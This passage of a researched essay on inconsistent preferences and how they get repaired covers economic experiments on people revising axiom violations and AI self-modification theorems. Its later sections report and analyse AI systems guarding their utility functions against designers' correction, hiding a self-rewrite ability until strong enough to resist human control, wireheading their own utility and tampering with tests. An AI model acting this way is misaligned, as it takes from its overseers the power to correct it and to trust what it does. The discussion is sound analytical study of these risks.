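Reflection is therefore valuable, because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them. If the versions are equally likely and turn out to be worth 14 and 6, the average is still 10, but she can now choose the one worth 14. If there is only an even chance that they differ this way, and otherwise both are worth 10, she can expect 12, so thinking about the spare room is worth up to 2 units of effort. She gains this only if she can choose the version. If the landlord decided how she used the room, she would still expect only 10.

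The requirement about averages is a useful test. Ulysses can predict that the sirens' song will make him value staying on the island more than he does now, so he can't regard hearing it as refining his values. The same goes for the flat-hunter if it can predict that new colleagues will make it care more about living near the office.

But a change of values can pass this test if nobody can predict its direction. Suppose a pill would make the tenant love either solitude or company, with equal probability. Afterwards she would value the study at 14 and the lodger at 6, or the other way round. Each option's average value is still 10, so the theorem's mathematics would justify taking the pill just as it justifies reflection. London and Mohseni exclude such cases by stipulating that their agents are specifying existing commitments more precisely. So their theorem shows that clarifying values can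 benefit an agent, but meeting the theorem's conditions doesn't prove that a change is a clarification.

The theorem also can't break a cycle, because it assumes that the agent starts with a utility function. The flat-hunter doesn't have one, so there is no present value for reflection to preserve on average. Another of London and Mohseni's theorems, which is closer to the flat-hunter's problem, concerns an agent with two values that favour different options and no agreed way to weigh them. By splitting an option, the agent may discover a version that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on one. If the agent can't rule this out, the theorem guarantees only that it has some chance of happening, and the chance may be tiny.

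Suppose the flat-hunter learns that A comes with a free 5 m² storeroom and that a bike path from its door to the office cuts the journey to 20 minutes. With the storeroom and a bicycle, A offers 60 m² and a 20-minute journey for €900. It is as large as B, as close to work as C and cheaper than either. The agent can choose A without deciding what a shorter journey is worth. Its preferences between the three flats as it first understood them still form a cycle, but it no longer has to act on them.

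Conflicts between people can end the same way. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Neither has to give up a goal or persuade the other to change.

### What an observer can infer

An outside observer has to distinguish an agent's goals from its errors to apply any of these tests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't be done from behaviour alone. They represent an agent's goals by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the agent's biases, turns R into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

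Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. These explanations all predict that the flat-hunter will choose A over B, B over C and C over A:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Low rent, space and a short journey | It ignores small differences |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed list of choices |
| To make exactly these choices | It always does what it wants most at that moment |
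| High rent, cramped rooms and a long journey | It reliably gets the opposite of what it wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observations wouldn't help. Asking the agent wouldn't help either, because its answers are also behaviour that the observer already knows.

It is natural to hope that the sensible explanation is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second and third rows of the table need little more than the list of choices itself, whereas the first also has to separate goals from biases, and they argue that this makes it longer. The last row is about as simple as the first. To get from one to the other, we only have to reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it again:

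(−p)(−R) = p(R).

These comparisons depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their conclusions hold in any reasonable language, though they admit that how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

An assistant that acts on its guess about someone's goals could make severe mistakes if it assumes nothing about the person's planner. Whatever it does, some reward function will fit all the evidence and give it at least half the largest possible loss.

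Yet people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about goals and errors that they didn't get from observation alone. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that agents don't systematically achieve the opposite of what they want, which lets us dismiss the last row of the table. It is much harder to find an assumption that settles whether the flat-hunter's preference for C on a bad morning expresses a goal or an error. We can still distinguish clarifying values from changing them, but only by assuming something about what agents like the flat-hunter are trying to do.

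### Idealised values

Yudkowsky used the story of Fred and the diamond to introduce a much more ambitious proposal. He suggested that a very powerful AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were and had developed further together. The AI would act on those wishes where they agreed.

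Yudkowsky describes three ways it can be hard to say what someone would want under such conditions. Spread means the result is unpredictable, as when Fred's wishes depend on choices he hasn't yet made. Muddle means the wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

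With the diamond, the distance is tiny, because Fred only has to look in the box. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to know how he would design one. He would need years of education, in which he would reject many of his community's beliefs and take up moral questions he can't yet ask. Yudkowsky expects different possible futures for Fred to lead to different designs, and wonders whether the present Fred would recognise any of those future selves. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist curious about an abstract mathematical game. Education could turn the first into the second, but it is hard to believe that it would only clarify what he had wanted all along.

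The result may also depend on the order of the steps. A reader commenting on *CEV*, a post about the tension between the proposal's two halves, argues that agreement becomes harder to reach the further we extrapolate people's wishes. The reader would therefore make humanity's wishes coherent before extrapolating them. The same choice arises for a single agent. If the flat-hunter first decides that living closer to work isn't worth €50 a month, later news of a faster bus from C may not change its mind. If it hears about the bus before resolving the cycle, it may decide to give up some floor space instead.

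Yudkowsky responds to such problems with caution. When people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave their options open, and when the result is too chaotic, it should ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. It should also give distant future selves more power to veto an action than to demand one. His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, likewise has the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. The 2004 proposal sets a much stricter limit for humans helping their friends, which is that they shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to.

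These safeguards reduce the harm from a bad extrapolation, but someone still has to choose the procedure. The flat-hunter would have good reason to accept a ranking that every reasonable procedure produced. If the procedures produce different rankings, choosing between them is much like choosing a repair. Yudkowsky would leave this choice to the people concerned, extrapolating their wishes in the way they would want. That works for Fred and his hatred, because Fred has a settled view about which of his desires should count. The flat-hunter may have no such view, and might want its tiredness to count when it is on the bus but not when reading its bank statement.

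## What do people do when shown their own inconsistencies?

People who can't say which of their desires should count may still have a view about whether their preferences should be consistent. If they see an inconsistency as a mistake and correct it, the correction looks like a clarification, because it brings their choices into line with a standard they already accepted. If they understand the requirement to be consistent but stand by their choices, anyone who makes their preferences consistent is imposing a standard on them. Since the 1960s, researchers have been running experiments to find out which happens.

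### Arguing about Allais's problem

Savage saw his violation in Allais's problem as a slip and reversed one of his answers. His four lotteries, set out by ticket, were as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

When Leonard Savage considered Allais's choice problem, he first preferred lottery 1, a certain fortune, to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. These preferences together violate the independence axiom, and he then switched from lottery 4 to lottery 3. He granted that preferences are subjective and so can't be wrong in the ordinary sense, but thought they could be wrong in a subtler sense. Allais thought the original answers were reasonable, because certainty has a value that the expected-utility calculation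 leaves out.

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Their 29 subjects made choices of this kind, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. Violations were still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

Economists in Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money. The 60 people who had violated independence read Savage's argument, and 32 of them switched to choices that satisfied it. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 of them switched to choices that violated it. The number of violators went from 60 to 61. The violations had been split about equally between the two directions, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed Allais's pattern. Half of the people Savage persuaded had started with the opposite pattern, which neither argument defends.

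Savage's argument persuades people, but so does Allais's, which makes it hard to claim that those who moved towards independence had been committed to it all along.

### Accepting a rule before breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this problem by asking 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they accepted before showing them any violations. For each rule, subjects could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. If a subject accepted transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, they would automatically get A rather than C. Subjects saw the rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. One randomly drawn decision determined their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they wanted to follow.

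The experiment covered transitivity, independence and four other rules:

- Dominance: choose the lottery that gives the better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, also pick A when only A and B are available.
- Branch independence: if two lotteries share an outcome, replacing it with another shared outcome doesn't change your choice. This is the rule that Savage's first answers broke.
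- Repetition: if you pick A over B once, pick A over B every time.

Some students might accept any rule an experimenter offered them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, anyone who picks A over B and B over C must pick C over A, which creates the same cycle as the flat-hunter's.

Next, the students answered 33 lottery questions, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the rules when answering them. Finally, each student saw every conflict between a rule they had accepted and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

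| Rule | Accepted the rule | Accepted its opposite | Conflicts where they changed lotteries to fit the rule | Conflicts where they dropped the rule | Conflicts they left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
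| Repetition | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

Students who had accepted a rule were no better at following it than those who hadn't. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But across all 468 conflicts, students changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in only 13 per cent. With the opposite rules, they dropped the rule in 35 per cent of conflicts and changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent.

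Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person wouldn't keep it after understanding what it implies. They conclude only that violations can be mistakes in this sense. Students also left 37 per cent of the conflicts alone, perhaps partly because they were tired. In another version of the experiment, where rejecting a rule cost $1, students left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

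### Which rules do people want to follow?

These totals combine six rules and give more weight to students who had more conflicts to resolve. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, corrected for this weighting and reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They found that students were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

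They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people and found the same effect, but it was much smaller. On average, participants corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite, compared with 71 and 17 per cent in the original experiment. Just over half of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully.

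Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see violations of only these two rules as mistakes. This conclusion is too strong, because students corrected 79 per cent of their violations of repetition. The comparison failed for repetition because hardly anyone had accepted the opposite rule, as Bayle and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence on independence gives Savage less support. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their lottery choices to fit it in 31 per cent of conflicts, and those who had accepted its opposite changed theirs to fit that in 31 per cent too. If people are as willing to revise towards an absurd rule as towards independence, their revisions are poor evidence that they wanted to satisfy independence. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may reject independence, or may not see how it applies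 when one lottery is a mixture of others. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the two would call for very different repairs.

Transitivity, which the flat-hunter violates, does better. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found strong support for it without first asking anyone to accept a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and described the same investments in several ways, for instance as two gambles in a row and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, and let the student change either answer or both. When a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers invited the student to rank the options but didn't require it.

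The survey also asked students to reconsider some answers that already agreed. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later changed only 2 per cent of these, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to make them change their minds. They made 46 per cent of their conflicting pairs consistent and resolved 73 per cent of cycles. Over the two sessions, inconsistencies between descriptions fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the number possible, and cycles from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

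Yet before making any choices, 54 per cent of these students had said they could imagine preferring one prize to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. People can apparently understand how someone might have cyclic preferences without wanting such preferences themselves.

One kind of inconsistency didn't become rarer. Students' investment choice for age 50 depended on whether they had also had to turn down a safe investment at 35 in about 14 per cent of cases, both at the start and at the end. A premise of the money-pump argument is that options you have already turned down no longer matter, and some of these students may disagree. But the earlier choice made them more cautious about as often as it made them less cautious, which doesn't suggest a shared principle.

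### Standing by a violation

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Of the 237 people they tested in Bonn, 83 per cent accepted the dominance rule, 68 per cent transitivity, 54 per cent a rule that treats lotteries with the same odds alike, and only 40 per cent branch independence.

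Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Counting each person's record on each rule as one case, they found no initial violation in 59 per cent of cases and a violation that fit one of these definitions in 25 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of these violations were intentional. The share was 45 per cent for dominance, 73 per cent for transitivity, 75 per cent for the rule about equal odds and 91 per cent for branch independence.

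One likely reason is that they used lotteries that give people a motive to break the rules. For example, someone who dislikes regret could have cyclic preferences among these three lotteries.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Q | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| R | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Each column is an event, so whoever picks one lottery can see what another would have paid. Someone choosing between P and Q may pick Q, because they would hate to get €5 when they could have had €14. Between Q and R they may pick R, to avoid getting €3 when they could have had €9. But between R and P they may pick P, to avoid getting €9 when they could have had €24. When Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden offered similar lotteries to 100 people in an earlier experiment, 21 of them chose in this cycle. If these people care about regret, €9 with regret is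 a different outcome from €9 without it, just as taking the last apple was a different option for Erna, and their preferences may not be inconsistent.

The questions that Nielsen and Rehbeck used to test dominance were quite different. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, give this example:

| Lottery | First line | Second line | Third line |
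|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $16 | 85% chance of $19 |
| B | 5% chance of $2 | 5% chance of $3 | 90% chance of $19 |

B is better than A because it moves 5 per cent of the probability from $2 to $3 and another 5 per cent from $16 to $19. But anyone who compares the lotteries line by line will notice that A pays $16 where B pays $3. People can easily pick A by mistake, though it is hard to think of a reason for sticking with it. Experiments with questions like this will find more mistakes than experiments with questions about regret, even with the same participants.

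The two experiments also differed in other ways.

| Feature | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on offer | Plausible rules, their opposites and some meaningless ones | Plausible rules only |
| What subjects were accepting | A "rule" | A "choice assistant" |
| Who could revise | People who had accepted a rule and broken it | Everyone |
| How they revised | One conflict at a time | All choices relevant to a rule together |
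| Wording of the revision screen | Explained why the choices broke the rule | Reminded people what they and the assistant would choose |

In Ohio, absurd alternatives may have made the plausible rules look more attractive. Seeing all their choices together may have helped people in Bonn notice that they kept breaking a rule and conclude that they didn't want to follow it.

Part of the disagreement is about whom to count. If Herweg and colleagues leave out everyone who didn't accept the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, the share of intentional violations falls by about 30 percentage points for every rule, from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance, for example, and from 91 to 63 per cent for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues also showed their lotteries to another 112 people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't draw attention to regret. In the 2024 version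 of their paper, they analyse this group by Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. The group dropped the rule in 36 per cent of conflicts and changed their lotteries to fit it in 11 per cent, compared with 14 and 44 per cent for the same four rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The format therefore seems to matter little, but Herweg and colleagues didn't test the other changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

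Both ways of counting are biased. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people no chance to revise if they had rejected a rule from the start, though these people are the most likely to break it on purpose. But Herweg and colleagues' category of intentional violations is probably too broad. Someone can decline a choice assistant because they like making their own decisions, or because they expect to follow the rule without help. If they then break the rule and leave everything unchanged, the violation still counts as intentional. The person had changed their mind about the rule in only 29 per cent of the intentional cases, so most of these people had never accepted it.

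### Did the corrections reveal an existing preference?

People may also correct their choices to please the experimenter. Choosing what they thought the experimenters wanted made up only 1 per cent of the Cornell students' explanations for revising a conflict, and 3 per cent of their explanations for leaving one alone. But people may not admit to this motive or even notice it. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules show that students didn't accept just any rule, but a student who wants to please can probably guess that an economist prefers transitivity to its opposite.

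Even a sincere correction doesn't show that the person had a consistent preference all along. The flat-hunter could accept transitivity without knowing which of the three preferences to give up. Nielsen and Rehbeck recorded whether students' revised choices followed the rule, but they didn't design the experiment to find out what kind of preferences the students ended up with.

One of their online participants said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had changed all of them to follow it. This person seems to have used the rule to settle choices where they had no firm preference. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lotteries to fit independence in 36 per cent of conflicts and dropped independence in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If corrections brought out what people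 would want after careful thought, we might expect the more reflective people to favour independence more strongly than the others did.

When asked to explain their revisions, the Cornell students said in 46 per cent of cases that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and in 38 per cent that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for consistency, because they take the second to mean that students now understood their preferences better. That may be right, but a student whose preferences had changed would give the same answer. When students refused to rank options that formed a cycle, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred.

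The second session at Cornell is a better test of whether reconsidering uncovered preferences that students already had. If it did, their final choices should have been the same in both sessions. Their first answers in the two sessions agreed 68 per cent of the time, and their final answers 72 per cent. Most of these students faced different amounts of money in the second session, which might have been a good reason to choose differently. But even among those who faced the same amounts, agreement only rose from 73 to 78 per cent. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably take the increase as evidence that students were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. But the increase is small compared with the fall of almost two thirds in the rate of inconsistencies between descriptions. More than a fifth of the final choices still differed between sessions, so some of the students' consistency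 probably came from decisions they made on the day.

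## Would an inconsistent agent rewrite itself, and which goals would survive?

The Cornell students could make their choices consistent one week and choose differently a few weeks later. A program that can edit its own code could make such a repair permanent by writing the repaired preferences into the version of itself that makes all its later choices, so it would matter much more which repair it picked.

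### Wanting to be rational and wanting to stay the same

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) expects almost any sufficiently powerful AI to rewrite itself. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* describes several "drives", or tendencies that such systems will have unless their designers counteract them. One is self-improvement, since an AI with better algorithms will do better at its task from then on. But if a rewrite subtly alters its goals, it will keep doing worse by its present standards, so it will first try to work out exactly what its goals are.

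Omohundro also expects the AI to want to be rational, in the sense of maximising expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argues that evolution and economic competition correct only the weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, whereas an AI that can inspect itself will look for every possible weakness and remove them all, if this doesn't take too many resources.

He then argues that the AI will protect its utility function, because its future selves will serve its present goals best if they share them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. An agent may make an exception when changing its goals would serve its present ones. For example, a system that has become very poor might accept payment to take on the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one that visibly adds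 a desire for revenge to its utility function might deter its enemies.

In an earlier talk, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium: Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (2007), Omohundro presents these claims as one argument: self-improving AIs will want to be rational, a rational agent has a utility function, and any change to that function would be a "disaster" for the agent. This works for an agent that has a utility function from the start. But an agent with a preference cycle has no utility function to protect, and it can only become rational by giving up a preference it now has. Its wish to be rational is a reason to reverse one of the preferences in the cycle, but if it guards its present preferences, it also has a reason to refuse any such reversal.

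Clarifying its goals might resolve this if designers had hidden a consistent goal somewhere in its code. But Omohundro himself notes that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. The flat-hunter is like this, and has no underlying rate at which it would trade one goal for another.

The post *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that Omohundro's argument assumes the AI is already fairly rational. An image classifier could get a perfect score by tampering with the test so that every image belongs to the same class, but ordinary learning algorithms don't seem to try this. The post suggests that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes make themselves more rational, but only up to a limit that depends on where they start.

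One commenter replies with the example of an agent that is perfectly rational except that it is certain 51 is prime. If it designs a successor, it has no reason to build in this certainty, because it thinks any intelligent agent could establish the fact for itself. The successor will then discover that 51 is 3 times 17, so the agent will have got rid of its flaw without recognising it. This wouldn't fix the flat-hunter's cycle, which doesn't depend on a factual mistake.

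### A theorem about self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's argument about protecting goals. In their model, with every action the agent does something in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can stay unchanged by choosing the same one again. In another version, it chooses its next policy, which is a complete set of instructions for acting. The agent adds up its utility over time, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

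They compare three ways an agent might evaluate its options.

| Type of agent | Which utility function it uses to judge the future | Who it assumes will make its later choices | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Its present self, though this doesn't affect the result | Gives itself a utility function that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self | Is indifferent to modifying itself |
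| Realistic | Its present one | Its modified self | Makes only harmless modifications |

Suppose an AI plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. A hedonistic agent will do this. If γ is 0.9, the most it can expect is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, and after the change it gets 10 however badly it plays. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving this utility.

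An ignorant agent predicts its later actions as if it will still be following its present instructions. It therefore expects to act the same way whether or not it rewrites itself, so it might damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent asks how the modified version would play and judges the result by its present utility function. It values an action at

expected value of [uₜ(next step) + γ · Vₜ(what the modified agent does afterwards)],

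where uₜ is its present utility function and Vₜ also measures value by uₜ. A version of itself that is content with any position would win fewer games, so a realistic agent leaves the bug alone.

The proof works one step at a time. Suppose the agent's policy is the best one by its original utility function, u₁, and it considers a new policy that would do worse by u₁ after some event that could happen. The old policy would do better after that event and at least as well after every other, so the new policy has lower expected utility and the agent won't choose it. Its next version will therefore also act optimally by u₁, and so will every later version, by the same reasoning.

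In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) had already argued that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues read his proof as showing that an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it doesn't modify itself. They show that under every optimal policy, the only changes a realistic agent might make to itself are ones that don't affect how well it acts, such as speeding up its code.

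Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly tautological that an agent judging everything by u₁ will do well by u₁. The theorem's assumptions are more informative. The agent has to know what each rewrite would do. Its utility can depend only on what happens in the world, and the world can't respond to the rewrite itself. This last assumption excludes Omohundro's example of an agent that adopts a desire for revenge, because the desire only helps if the agent's enemies notice it. The theorem also assumes that the agent starts with a single utility function, which excludes the flat-hunter.

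### Which successor would the flat-hunter choose?

We can work out what an agent with cyclic preferences would do, although Everitt and colleagues don't discuss such agents. Suppose the flat-hunter is realistic, so it predicts which flat each modified version of itself would take and judges the result by its present preferences. It can turn itself into any of three successors by reversing one preference.

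| Successor | Its ranking | Preference reversed | Flat it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-successor | A, B, C | C over A | A |
| B-successor | B, C, A | A over B | B |
| C-successor | C, A, B | B over C | C |

The flat-hunter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so it prefers the A-successor to the B-successor, the B-successor to the C-successor, and the C-successor to the A-successor. Whichever successor it plans to become, it would rather become another. The proof therefore doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that is at least as good as every alternative, and the flat-hunter has none. John and David could agree on a contract to fill the gaps in their joint preferences because both of them gained from it, but for every repair the flat-hunter could make, there is another it prefers.

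The flat-hunter might still settle on a successor by considering designs one at a time and keeping whichever it prefers. If it starts with the A-successor and compares it with the B-successor, it keeps the A-successor. It then considers the C-successor and switches to that. The last design always wins, because the winner of the first comparison loses to the remaining design, so whoever sets the order determines which repair the agent makes. If a programmer charged €20 for every change of design, the flat-hunter could keep paying to switch and never install one. Once it did install one, the payments would stop, because all three successors have consistent preferences and would refuse to pay.

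The threat of exploitation doesn't settle the matter either. When the landlord makes the series of three offers, an unrepaired flat-hunter stays in A and loses €20. It would rather have A for free, so it prefers becoming the A-successor to staying as it is. But it prefers A less €20 to B, so it would rather be exploited than become the B-successor. It also prefers the B-successor to the C-successor, and the C-successor to staying as it is. Staying inconsistent is therefore part of a cycle too, and whether the flat-hunter prefers repairing its preferences to leaving them alone depends on the repair.

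The flat-hunter's preferences can still rule out some repairs. For example, it could become the C-successor either by deciding that its evenings matter more than room for guests or by ceasing to care about guests. Both versions take flat C. But suppose the landlord later offers a flat identical to C except for an extra 10 m², in return for an afternoon of moving boxes. The version that still wants room for guests might accept, while the other would decline. The present flat-hunter would want the extra space if it thought the space was worth an afternoon, so it has a reason to prefer the version that kept all its goals.

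An agent that expects to face many more choices can therefore prefer a repair that clarifies its values over one that discards a goal, even if it doesn't know how to weigh its goals against each other.

### Freezing Monday's preferences

An agent can also disagree with its later self, like the person who would wait for a second apple only if both dates were far off. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an AI that multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t). The AI can choose a reward worth 16 on Tuesday or one worth 30 on Wednesday.

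| When it compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Which it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

Economists would call this agent rational, because its preferences on any given day are complete and transitive. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that almost every way of discounting the future, apart from the standard one in economics, leads to such reversals. The theorem about realistic agents uses standard discounting, so it doesn't cover this agent either.

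On Monday, the AI can predict that its Tuesday self will spoil its plan. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could treat its future selves as other agents and rewrite its preferences to make them cooperate. It would replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the rewrite. If it does this on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. It then values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it waits, as it planned. But if it makes the rewrite on Tuesday instead, m is 0 that day, and it takes the 16. The same rewrite makes either Monday's or Tuesday's preferences permanent, depending on when the agent carries it out.

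The date of the rewrite still matters long afterwards. Ninety-nine days after Monday's rewrite, the agent gives rewards that day a weight of 1/100 and rewards the next day a weight of 1/101, so it would turn down 16 that day for 17 the next. An agent that was identical on Monday but waited until the 99th day to rewrite itself would take 16 that day over 30 the next. The first agent is patient because, on Monday, it cared almost equally about two days more than three months away.

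Miller and Yampolskiy say that the agent, by definition, can't accept that its Tuesday self will choose differently, because if it preferred Tuesday's weights on Monday, they would already be its weights. This is right if the weights reflect everything the agent cares about in the choice. But a person may want the 30 and also want to leave tomorrow's decision until tomorrow, and an agent with both desires may have good reason not to rewrite itself.

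### Reasons to leave the conflict alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give other reasons why an AI might keep its inconsistent preferences, at least for a while. Its creators may have made it unable to change them. If it is still under human control, it might hide its ability to rewrite itself until it is strong enough to resist. An AI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe might not want to lose even the few nanoseconds a rewrite would take. Relativity also complicates the rewrite, because the new weights depend on elapsed time, and an agent that travels close to the speed of light will measure less of it than a copy that stays at home.

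The agent could also control its future self without changing that self's preferences. For example, it might make its future self less intelligent or give it worse information, so that the future self trusts the old plan more than its own judgment. This is risky because the future self may then make bad decisions about everything else.

If the conflict is over money, access to a bank may resolve it without the agent rewriting itself. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money at that rate. If it could borrow against Wednesday's 30 at 10 per cent a day, it could have about 27 on Tuesday, which is more than 16. It would then choose the 30 on both days, so its unusual discounting would no longer cause a conflict in this case.

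An inconsistent agent might choose not to rewrite itself. The most relevant reason here is that it may be unable to remove a conflict without abandoning one of its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine someone who wants to marry an extremely charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. This person could end the conflict by making themselves not mind being neglected, but they might think this would change too much of who they are. An agent that cares about its goals may prefer to keep them all, even though it can't fully satisfy them together.

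### What the agent guards after a repair

Once the flat-hunter has become the A-successor, it has a consistent ranking to protect, and the theorem applies to it. It will refuse to become the C-successor, even though the original flat-hunter would have preferred that. The AI that rewrote itself on Monday will likewise refuse to adopt Tuesday's weights. Before the repair, the agent hasn't settled on a way of weighing its goals, so it can protect only what its conflicting preferences have in common, such as wanting more space when nothing else is at stake.

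Even if Omohundro is right that advanced agents will become rational and then guard their goals, we can't infer from their initial preferences which goals they will guard. That may depend on which design an agent considered last or when it discovered how to edit its code. Its values could also become consistent through ordinary learning, without the agent ever deciding to repair them.

This makes the period before the repair especially important to developers. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. They add that if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn, because it judges its later self by its current utility function. If misleading early evidence gave such an agent consistent but mistaken values, it would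 have a reason to keep them.

This problem needn't arise if the utility function stays fixed and the agent only learns facts. An agent that wants to do whatever its designers would approve of has a reason to keep learning what that is. But somebody has to specify whose approval counts and under what conditions, and if the designers' preferences are inconsistent, that again requires choosing how to repair them.

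### Rewriting and the capacity to learn

Rewriting can also damage an agent's ability to learn facts. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. A change may increase an agent's utility on its current evidence but undermine the conditions it needs to learn from limited evidence.

In the paper's example, a program labels points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of ten distinct points, so a program that has been given only ten points can label them all correctly without learning anything about the eleventh. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible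 way. For polynomials of degree up to 9, it is 10.

Wang and colleagues ask when some finite number of examples is guaranteed to bring a learner close to the best available rule, with high probability, whatever the data look like. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. If a program can keep raising the degree forever, that set's VC dimension is infinite and the guarantee is lost, even if each increase looked like an improvement when the program made it.

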